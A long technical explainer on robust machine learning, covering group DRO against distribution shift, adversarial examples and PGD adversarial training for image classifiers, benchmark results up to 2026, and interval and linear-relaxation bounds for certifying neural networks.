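All mistakes have the same loss, so an adversary who reweights examples can only shift weight from correct answers to mistakes. The damage therefore depends only on the error rate. If a classifier errs on 10% of cases, the worst half contains all its mistakes and has an error rate of 20%. For a classifier that errs on 20% of cases, the error rate in the worst half is 40%. The table also includes a Pearson ball with δ = 0.5, calculated from the variance formula.

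| Ordinary error | Error on the worst half | Worst error in the Pearson ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 31% |
| 20% | 40% | 48% |
| 40% | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 100% | 95% |

Each column puts the classifiers in the same order.

The theorem covers the zero-one loss and an adversary who may choose any joint distribution of inputs and labels within an f-divergence δ > 0 of the training distribution. A classifier whose worst-case error is below 100% has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. If a classifier's worst-case error is 100%, so is that of every classifier with the same or a higher ordinary error. Hu and colleagues prove this for the true distribution and for a finite sample, with no restriction on the family of classifiers. So a designer who chooses a penalty by its worst-case error on held-out data will choose the one with the lowest ordinary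 error.

The theorem does not apply to Wasserstein balls. An adversary who moves inputs does more harm to a classifier with many examples near its boundary, and two classifiers with equal error rates can have different numbers of examples there.

Designers also train on a convex loss instead of the zero-one loss, which could lead to a different classifier. Hu and colleagues also show that if the family contains every possible function and the designer knows the true distribution, worst-case training with a standard loss, such as the hinge loss, has a solution that makes the best possible predictions for the training distribution. For a finite sample and a limited family, they show that any solution of worst-case training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on badly classified examples.

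The second result supports their conclusion less strongly, because a steeper loss may pick a different classifier from a limited family, and that classifier could do better after some shifts. But a steeper loss also gives more influence to mislabelled examples and outliers. In experiments with linear classifiers on eight data sets, some used with two sets of labels, worst-case training had a higher average test error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. By the theorem, a classifier with a higher ordinary error than another has a worst-case error at least as high as the other's, so worst-case training did no better on the measure it was meant to improve.

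### Restricting the adversary to groups

The adversary in the theorem can weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues propose that the designer sort the examples into groups and let the adversary change only the groups' weights. The correct answers in a group then gain weight along with the mistakes.

Suppose the cases fall into two equal groups. Classifier A errs on 2% of one group and 18% of the other, while B errs on 12% of each, so their overall errors are 10% and 12%. An adversary who can pick any half of the cases can raise these to 20% and 24%, and A remains the better choice. An adversary who must pick one of the two groups can raise A's error to 18% but cannot raise B's, so B becomes the minimax choice.

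The groups might be the classes themselves, subtypes within a class, or data collected at different times and places. On a data set for predicting income, grouping by class reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On images of letters grouped by subtype, the worst-case error fell from 52.1% to 43.0%, but ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

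In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to neural networks that rely on misleading shortcuts. They made the Waterbirds data set by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, because only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions.

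Sagawa and colleagues form a group for each combination of label and shortcut, and let the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. The expected loss is linear in the groups' shares, so the worst mixture consists of a single group. Their method, group DRO, therefore minimises the highest average loss among the groups. It needs group labels for the training examples but not for new inputs.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(step size × loss), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network, in proportion to the group's weight, to reduce the example's loss. Groups with high losses thus gain influence over training. The run time is within 5% of ordinary training's.

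### Group DRO and regularisation

Group weights, like importance weights, have little effect on a network that can fit every training example, because the loss is near zero whichever group the adversary picks. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked best with a much heavier than usual penalty on the network's squared parameters, or with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data perfectly. The table gives accuracy on test data.

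| Data set and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Group DRO, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, heavy penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, heavy penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
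| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the worst group in the image data. A network that cannot fit every example must fail on some, and with ordinary training those are the rare ones. Group DRO helped considerably on Waterbirds even with standard regularisation, so it depended less on the heavy penalty there than on CelebA. That penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, and it did not help on MultiNLI.

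Small groups remain the hardest to generalise from. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. Under the heavy penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about three percentage points.

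A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often, which amounts to fixing the weights in advance. A wider search over settings gave the following worst-group accuracies.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image sets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement. Most of the benefit there came from giving rare groups more weight rather than from finding the worst group. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

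If the loss is convex, the minimax classifier is always a minimizer of the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights, though the designer has to solve the minimax problem to find them. For a neural network, there may be no such weights. In a simplified version of a counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues, one setting of the network has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, a second has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 on both. The third is the minimax choice. But for any fixed weights that add up to 1, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss never yields the third.

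### Subpopulations defined by the inputs alone

Group labels are often missing, and the law sometimes restricts their collection, as with the race of loan applicants in the United States. Duchi and colleagues restrict the adversary in another way. It may pick any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the inputs, but it cannot change how class labels depend on the inputs, so it can only choose among covariate shifts.

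The worst expected loss is again a CVaR, but of the average loss at each input instead of the losses on individual examples. Averaging first removes the effect of chance in the labels. Suppose 80% of inputs are common and have noisy labels, and the classifier errs 25% of the time at each of them. At each of the remaining, rare inputs, it errs 40% of the time. Its overall error is 28%, so an adversary who picks a fifth of the population case by case can pick only mistakes, for an error of 100%. An adversary who picks a fifth of the population by input does best by choosing the rare inputs, for an error of 40%. If the designer then cuts the error on rare inputs to 30%, the error under the second adversary falls to 30%, while the error under the first stays at 100%.

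The average loss at an input is hard to measure because most inputs occur only once. If several people have labelled the same input, the designer can average the loss over their labels. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the average loss changes gradually between inputs, at a rate of at most L. Their method smooths the losses over neighbouring examples before penalising the highest ones, so a single odd label among well-classified neighbours has little effect. Setting L = 0 gives ordinary training, and an infinite L lets the adversary weight each example separately.

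They tested linear classifiers on the COMPAS data, where the task is to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend. They split the test data in seven ways, by attributes such as age, race and sex, and recorded the error on the worse side of each split. Ordinary training gave errors of 37.5% to 44.6%. Training against an adversary that weighted examples separately raised the error on every split, by 1.2 to 10.9 percentage points depending on the split and the version of the method. Training against the adversary restricted to inputs, with L = 0.001, lowered the error by 1.1 to 2.6 points on six splits and raised it by 0.4 points on the other. These gains are modest given reported uncertainties of about one point, but the unrestricted adversary clearly increased the error.

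The same unrestricted adversary helped when the task was to predict people's ratings of how similar two words are. It nearly halved the error on the hardest 5% or so of pairs, and the restricted adversary reduced it further. This fits the argument of Hu and colleagues, which concerns the mismatch between the training loss and the zero-one loss, because the word task used absolute error for both training and testing.

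Fixing the label probabilities may be too optimistic. Income and location may affect reoffending and vary between racial groups, but the COMPAS data do not include them. Duchi and colleagues therefore limit how far such unrecorded factors can change the average loss at an input. As the designer raises this limit, the method approaches protection against the unrestricted adversary.

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

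Last-layer retraining is an alternative to group DRO that needs less computation. The designer trains a network normally, then refits only its final linear layer on data in which all groups are equally common. This can work if the earlier layers have learned to represent the bird as well as the background.

Recent comparisons differ on which method is better. *SAGE* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for last-layer retraining and 89.9% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures are 88.3% and 88.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better but took longer to converge, and suggests this is because it can adjust the whole network. Methods that draw on explanations of the network's decisions improved accuracy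 more on average.

Doing without group labels remains difficult. JTT, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, needs no group labels for its training examples, but it performs much better when the designer can use them to choose settings. In the *SAGE* comparison, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them.

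CVaR training doesn't use group labels either. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that it reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 90.7% on average. In a version where the training background always matches the bird, worst-group accuracy was 58.0%. The training data in that version contain no waterbirds on land, so there are none for reweighting to emphasize.

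Many benchmarks also make the designer's task easier than it would be in practice. *ProME* (2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, and sets of online comments and coloured digits, which each pair a label with one known shortcut. A designer who had not identified the shortcut would not know which groups to form.

Even with the right groups, group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group will be the same in use as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested existing methods when this assumption fails, by changing the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group. Most lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method lost less, and it lets the adversary change the distribution within each group as well as the groups' shares.

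## What happens when the classifier is a neural network?

Group DRO protects a neural network against changes in how often each kind of image occurs, but a network that does well on every group can still fail when an image changes very slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change a network's answer by altering an image so little that people saw no difference. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a way to find one in a single step.

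The usual adversary can change every number in the image by up to ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the standard limit is 8/255, where 255 is the difference between the darkest and brightest values. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78% of unchanged test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% under attack within this limit.

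Small changes can do this because their effects add up over many inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear score gives each number a weight of 0.02 or -0.02. An adversary who moves every number by 8/255, or about 0.031, in its most harmful direction shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.035.

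### The training problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, brought the problem back to robust optimisation. With θ for all the network's weights, they solve

minimise over θ the average over examples of (the maximum over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)),

where no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. Each image has its own allowance, as with interval data. The inner maximisation is the task of attacking a given network, and the outer minimisation is the task of training one that resists attack. A network with a very low value of this objective would resist every allowed change, including those that no one has thought of yet.

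For a linear classifier, the inner problem has the exact solution already given for measurement errors in a box, and the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of w. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, finds this worst change:

x + ε sign(the gradient of L with respect to x).

The slope of the logistic loss is never zero, so with w = (2, 1) and ε = 0.5, FGSM moves the faulty machine in one step from (3, 1) to (2.5, 0.5), the worst point in the box. The outer problem is also convex, so the designer can find the best robust linear classifier.

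A neural network offers neither advantage. It passes its input through layers that compute weighted sums and apply a non-linear function such as the ReLU, max(0, z). Suppose that a network has one input and one ReLU unit, that the adversary can pick any δ between -1 and 1, and that the margin is

1 - 0.5δ - 5 max(0, -δ - 0.4).

At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ increases, so FGSM picks δ = 1. The margin there is 0.5, so the network still classifies the input correctly. But at δ = -1 the margin is -1.5, and the network misclassifies it. Both ends of the interval are local maxima of the loss, and a search that follows the slope stops at whichever it reaches.

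If the loss were concave in δ, a search that could no longer increase it would have found the worst case. The same is true for a linear classifier, whose loss depends on δ only through a linear function. Otherwise, the loss found by a gradient search is only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so the robust accuracy measured with it can be too high but never too low. In FDROP's dual, any permitted z and v gave an upper limit on the damage, so any error overstated it.

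### Searching in small steps

Mądry and colleagues search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step:

new x = the allowed point nearest to x + α sign(the gradient of L with respect to x),

where α is the step size. For a box, finding the nearest allowed point means clipping each pixel to its range. If a pixel has a recorded value of 100 and ε is 8, a search that has reached 105 in steps of 2 goes on to 107 and then stops at 108.

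The search starts from a random point in the box. In the one-dimensional example, 30% of starts fall below -0.4 and lead to the mistake at δ = -1. The probability that twenty independent starts all miss it is less than 0.1%.

Random starts cannot cover a box with 3,072 dimensions in this way, so how well PGD works depends on the shape of the loss in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images. The searches ended at points far apart, but the losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

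Adversarial training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and run PGD on each example to find a harmful change.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the changed examples, and move the weights a little way against it.
4. Discard the changed examples and draw the next batch.

The search takes up most of the computing time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for an iteration with a 10-step search at nine times that of an ordinary one.

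### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 3 treats the harmful change as fixed, although a different network would have a different worst change. The justification is a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over the allowed δ. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) gives an exact statement. If the allowed set is compact and the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and is continuous in θ and δ, then φ changes in any direction r at the rate

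the maximum of r·(gradient of L with respect to θ at δ*), over all worst changes δ*.

If the worst change δ* is unique, the gradient of φ is the gradient of L at δ*. We can check this with the linear classifier, whose worst margin is y(w·x + b) minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When no weight is zero, the gradient of this margin with respect to w is yx - ε sign(w), which equals y(x + δ*), the gradient of the ordinary margin at the changed input.

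When several changes are equally bad, a step that makes one of them less harmful can make another worse. Suppose two changes, A and B, both cause a loss of 1, and that adjusting two of the weights by u and v gives losses of

A: 1 + 2u + v
B: 1 - u + v.

A designer whose search found A would move u and v against A's gradient, (2, 1). With u = -0.2 and v = -0.1, the loss from A falls to 0.5 but the loss from B rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

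In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample of this sort to a corollary in the work of Mądry and colleagues. Under that corollary, the gradient at one worst change always yields a direction that lowers φ. The failure does not depend on the step size. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues' method looks for a direction that works for several harmful changes together, and it raised robustness faster early in training. However, PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both very common components, and they report that current theory cannot explain why.

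Besides ties, the theorem and practice differ because ReLU units give the loss kinks where it has no gradient, and because PGD finds only approximate maxima. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) points out that algorithms based on Danskin's theorem need to compute the inner maximum efficiently, which is not possible in general when the inner problem is non-concave. In the one-dimensional example, a designer who trained at δ = 1 would be improving a point where the network was already right. Mądry and colleagues conceded that the theorem's conditions do not hold and relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

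The adversary may also be maximising the wrong quantity, because a change that produces a higher log loss doesn't always cause a mistake. Suppose one change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two other classes 30% each, while a second change gives the correct class 45% and a wrong one 50%. The adversary chooses the first change because its log loss is higher (0.92 against 0.80 in natural logarithms), but only the second causes a mistake. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the adversary should aim for mistakes while the designer minimises a smooth loss. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the adversary isn't maximising the same loss that the designer minimises.

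### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained one network on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, and another on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. The table gives both networks' accuracy. The accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM.

| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
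| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD: 100 steps and 20 starts (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD against a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The last row represents an attacker who cannot inspect the network and so prepares the changes on a similar one.

Network size mattered more than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from unchanged images. A boundary that keeps the whole box around each image on the right side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves.

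Training against FGSM at these values of ε gave no protection against PGD. A network can lower its loss under FGSM by bending the loss around each training image so that one large step lands where the loss is low, as in the one-dimensional example. Researchers call the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at ε = 12/255 had a clean accuracy of 80.23% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. With a modified single-step method, the figures were 71.12% and 32.13%. Single-step training avoids most of the computation that the search requires, but a designer who tested such a network only with FGSM could miss this failure.

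### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

A defence can look strong because the attack is weak, and some defences disable the attack without removing the adversarial examples. If a network first rounds every pixel to one of a few values, its output stays the same under tiny changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no gradient to follow, but an attacker can still find harmful changes by trial and error or by computing them on another network. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem in text classifiers, where extreme confidence can hide the gradients an attack needs.

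Researchers often chose the attacks used to test their own defences, which left room for such mistakes. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, replaces that choice with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, including improved versions of PGD and an attack that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. According to *RobustBench*, a large study found that AutoAttack gave more accurate estimates than the original publications in almost every case.

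The early leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists four published defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Other defences were more robust. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two percentage points below their own estimate of 45.8%.

A fixed test is reliable only for networks that it can attack properly. Croce and colleagues therefore accept only defences that generally have nonzero gradients, produce their output without randomness, and do not solve an optimisation problem for each input, though they make an exception for defences with a proof. They also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, because developers may learn to pass AutoAttack without making their networks more robust. For five entries on the early leaderboard, the developers'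 own attacks found more mistakes than AutoAttack, by at most 0.06 percentage points.

Weaker attacks still give noticeably higher accuracy figures. For the modified single-step method at ε = 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs several individual attacks but calls AutoAttack the most widely accepted benchmark for reliability.

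### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the highest robust accuracy in the benchmark table of Croce and colleagues is 73.71%, for a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported 75.28% in *MeanSparse* after altering a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The benchmark table lists their network at 73.10%, so the higher figure is doubtful.

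ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual limit is 4/255. Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% there, up from an earlier best of 59.56%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) confirmed results for four other robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The best had a clean accuracy of 79.7% and scored 62.3% under AutoAttack, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. A cautious estimate is that the best networks withstand attack on about 60% of ImageNet images.

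These records are old for a fast-moving field. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models from the benchmark and found none more recent than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their models.

### Larger networks and generated images

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74% between 2017 and 2024, while most of the method stayed the same. The entries listed by Croce and colleagues give a rough idea of what changed. WideResNet-70-16, a large network trained in 2020 on only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, had a robust accuracy of 57.14%. In 2021, the same design reached 66.10% with additional images from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. Images from a better generative model raised this to 70.69% in 2023.

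Larger networks also scored higher. With the generated images of 2021, a much smaller network scored 58.50% and a medium-sized one 63.38%. The small network with extra data therefore did slightly better than the large one without it. Training recipes improved over these years too, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the two effects more systematically. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

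loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and B and E both depend on the quality of the images. When the images are good, the formula recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its computing budget. With the same budget, a network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder's 267 million.

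Their fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This is a long extrapolation, since their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train, but it suggests that larger versions of the same method will not solve the problem with any reasonable amount of computation.

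### Are the labels still right?

The ceiling near 90% may reflect a fault in the test. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 images that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid, based on the three people's answers and GPT-4's. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the three people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned a picture of a horse, for example, into a convincing picture of something else.

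The minimax problem assumes that every member of the uncertainty set keeps its original label. If the set includes an image changed so much that it now shows a cat, the objective counts "cat" as a mistake. FDROP had the same problem when its adversary deleted so many pixels that a 5 looked like a 3. Excluding images that no longer match their labels raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small, and its participants had designed the experiment, but the finding shows that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

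Robustness inside the box is also little evidence of how a network handles inputs far from the training images. Reznik and colleagues used a generative model to create 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. That figure alone is weak evidence, because each person's answer must match exactly one of the two networks, so the average is always 50%. A better test used 17 robust networks that played no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

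### Robust overfitting

Generated images help partly because adversarial training overfits easily. In ordinary training, test accuracy often holds steady or improves even if training continues after the network fits every example. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, as Rice, Wong and Kolter documented in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). The usual remedy is early stopping, at the point where robust accuracy on held-out images is highest.

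With very little data, adversarial training may give lower robust accuracy than no protection. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) showed this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for some changes that people can see, although adversarial training helps when there is enough data.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their networks on nearly every generated image only once, which left little opportunity to memorise. Even so, overfitting began sooner when the images were of poor quality. A network can learn the peculiarities of a bad generative model as well as those of a small sample, so producing more images doesn't make up for their poor quality.

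### Protection against other kinds of change

The box with ε = 8/255 and the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 are standard uncertainty sets for CIFAR-10, but neither contains the other, so training for one gives no guarantee for the other. The ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single one of the image's 3,072 numbers, which is about 16 times the limit in the box. A corner of the box lies 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.7 from the original image, more than three times the radius of the ball.

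The two machines at (0, 0) and (3, 4) show the effect for linear classifiers. The best classifier for spheres, with w = (0.24, 0.32), tolerates Euclidean errors of up to 2.5 but box errors of only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The best classifier for boxes, with w = (0, 0.5), tolerates errors of up to 2 of either kind. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues more generally that a designer must widen the margin in the geometry of the allowed changes, and that earlier methods fell short because gradient descent has a built-in bias toward its own geometry.

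A network trained to resist changes up to a certain size can fail on slightly larger changes of the same kind. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just beyond ε = 0.3, the size used in training. It withstood fairly large Euclidean changes in their tests, but they tested this only with PGD, so its true resistance may be lower.

Changes that occur naturally can be harder still. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog changes large areas of an image smoothly and by much more than 8/255, so training inside the small box did not cover such changes. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training helps on average across all corruption types in that data set, so fog is an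 unfavourable case.

### Training against several kinds at once

A real attacker can choose the kind of change after seeing which ones the network resists. Robust accuracy reported for one kind at a time may therefore overstate how well the network would withstand such an attacker. If 70% of images withstand every change in the box and 60% withstand every change in the ball, between 30% and 60% withstand both. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 networks under three different measures of size and reports that this exposed worst-case failures that testing under a single measure had missed.

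The minimax approach extends naturally to this situation. The uncertainty set becomes the union of the separate sets, and the designer solves

minimise over θ the average over examples of (the maximum over kinds of change, and over δ of that kind, of L(θ; x + δ, y)).

The training loop can run one search for each kind of change and update the network on the most harmful result. Averaging the losses over the kinds would be simpler, but the average can fall while the network remains vulnerable to one of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains networks against several kinds of change at once. It notes that adversarial training seems to work well in practice, at least against the kinds of change used in training.

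The union is most useful against an opponent who will look for the weakest point. However, it requires a longer search for every image and, like any larger uncertainty set, may raise the worst-case loss, so the network may need more weights and more data. The designer must also specify the kinds of change in advance. A union of boxes and balls small enough to preserve the labels would still leave out heavy fog.

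## Can the worst case be proved for a neural network?

An attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Even if it finds no harmful change in the box around an image, one may still exist.

With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A proof needs a computable lower bound on this margin over all allowed changes to the input. If the bound is positive, no allowed change alters the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which such a proof succeeds. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

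### Interval bounds

The simplest way to get such a limit is to follow ranges of values through the network. If each input j can lie anywhere within rⱼ of a central value cⱼ, a weighted sum w·x + b differs from w·c + b by at most

|w₁|r₁ + ... + |w_d|r_d.

This is the formula for a linear classifier with errors in a box, applied to one unit at a time. A ReLU turns a range from l to u into a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Repeating the two steps layer by layer gives a range for each output and takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

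The weakness of interval bounds is that they ignore how the values depend on each other. Take the network

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(-x), for x between -1 and 1.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) equals |x|, so its true maximum for x between -1 and 1 is 1. Both x and -x range from -1 to 1, so each ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 1, and the interval bound on the sum is 2. The sum can't reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and -1 at once. If the margin is 1.5 - f(x), its true minimum is 0.5, but the interval bound only shows that it is at least -0.5, so the proof fails.

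Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, examined a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. Under small changes to the inputs, one output ranged only from 1.81 to 1.85, but its interval bounds were -11.68 and 13.47.

### The triangle relaxation

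Wong and Kolter get a tighter bound from linear programming. Suppose that the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU over this range is a bent line. The smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle, made up of the points (t, v) with

v ≥ 0, v ≥ t, and v ≤ u(t - l)/(u - l).

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation.

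Replacing every ReLU with its triangle makes all the constraints linear, so a linear program can find the relaxed network's highest output. The relaxed network can produce every output that the real one can, and some others, so its maximum is an upper bound on the real maximum.

In the example, l = -1 and u = 1 for both units. The top edges of the triangles give

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (-x + 1)/2 = 1,

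which is the true maximum. The relaxation keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same x, so the terms in x cancel. The margin 1.5 - f(x) now has a proved lower limit of 0.5.

### A bound from one backward pass

Solving a linear program of this size for every image and every rival class would take too long, so Wong and Kolter use its dual. As in FDROP's dual, any permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid limit, so the designer doesn't need the best one. Wong and Kolter found that a single backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes gradients in training, produces a permitted choice.

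The pass starts from the margin and works back towards the input, recording how strongly each unit affects the margin. Where a unit's input is always positive, the effect passes through unchanged, and where it is always negative, the effect becomes zero. Where the input can have either sign, the pass multiplies the effect by u/(u - l), the slope of the triangle's top edge. At the input this produces a vector v, and

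margin ≥ v·x + constant - ε‖v‖₁ - (a charge for each unit of uncertain sign that lowers the margin),

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of v. Apart from the last term, this is the worst margin of a linear classifier with weights v under errors of up to ε in every input. If the changes are limited by another norm, the dual of that norm takes the place of ‖v‖₁. If no unit's sign is uncertain, the network is linear throughout the box and the bound is exact.

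In the example, the two units' effects cancel at the input, so v = 0. Each unit lowers the bound by 1/2, giving 1.5 - 1/2 - 1/2 = 0.5, as before.

The pass requires l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter compute these by treating each hidden unit in turn as an output, starting with the earliest layers. This step scales worst, because it takes one pass for every number in the input and another for every unit of uncertain sign.

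### Why a gap usually remains

The triangles gave the exact answer for f, but two more units are enough to spoil this. Let the output be

f(x) - relu(2x - 1) - relu(-2x - 1).

Its true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5 and x = -0.5. At x = 0, the first two units both output 0, but the triangles allow each to output 0.5. The new units subtract nothing there, so the relaxed maximum is 1, twice the true one.

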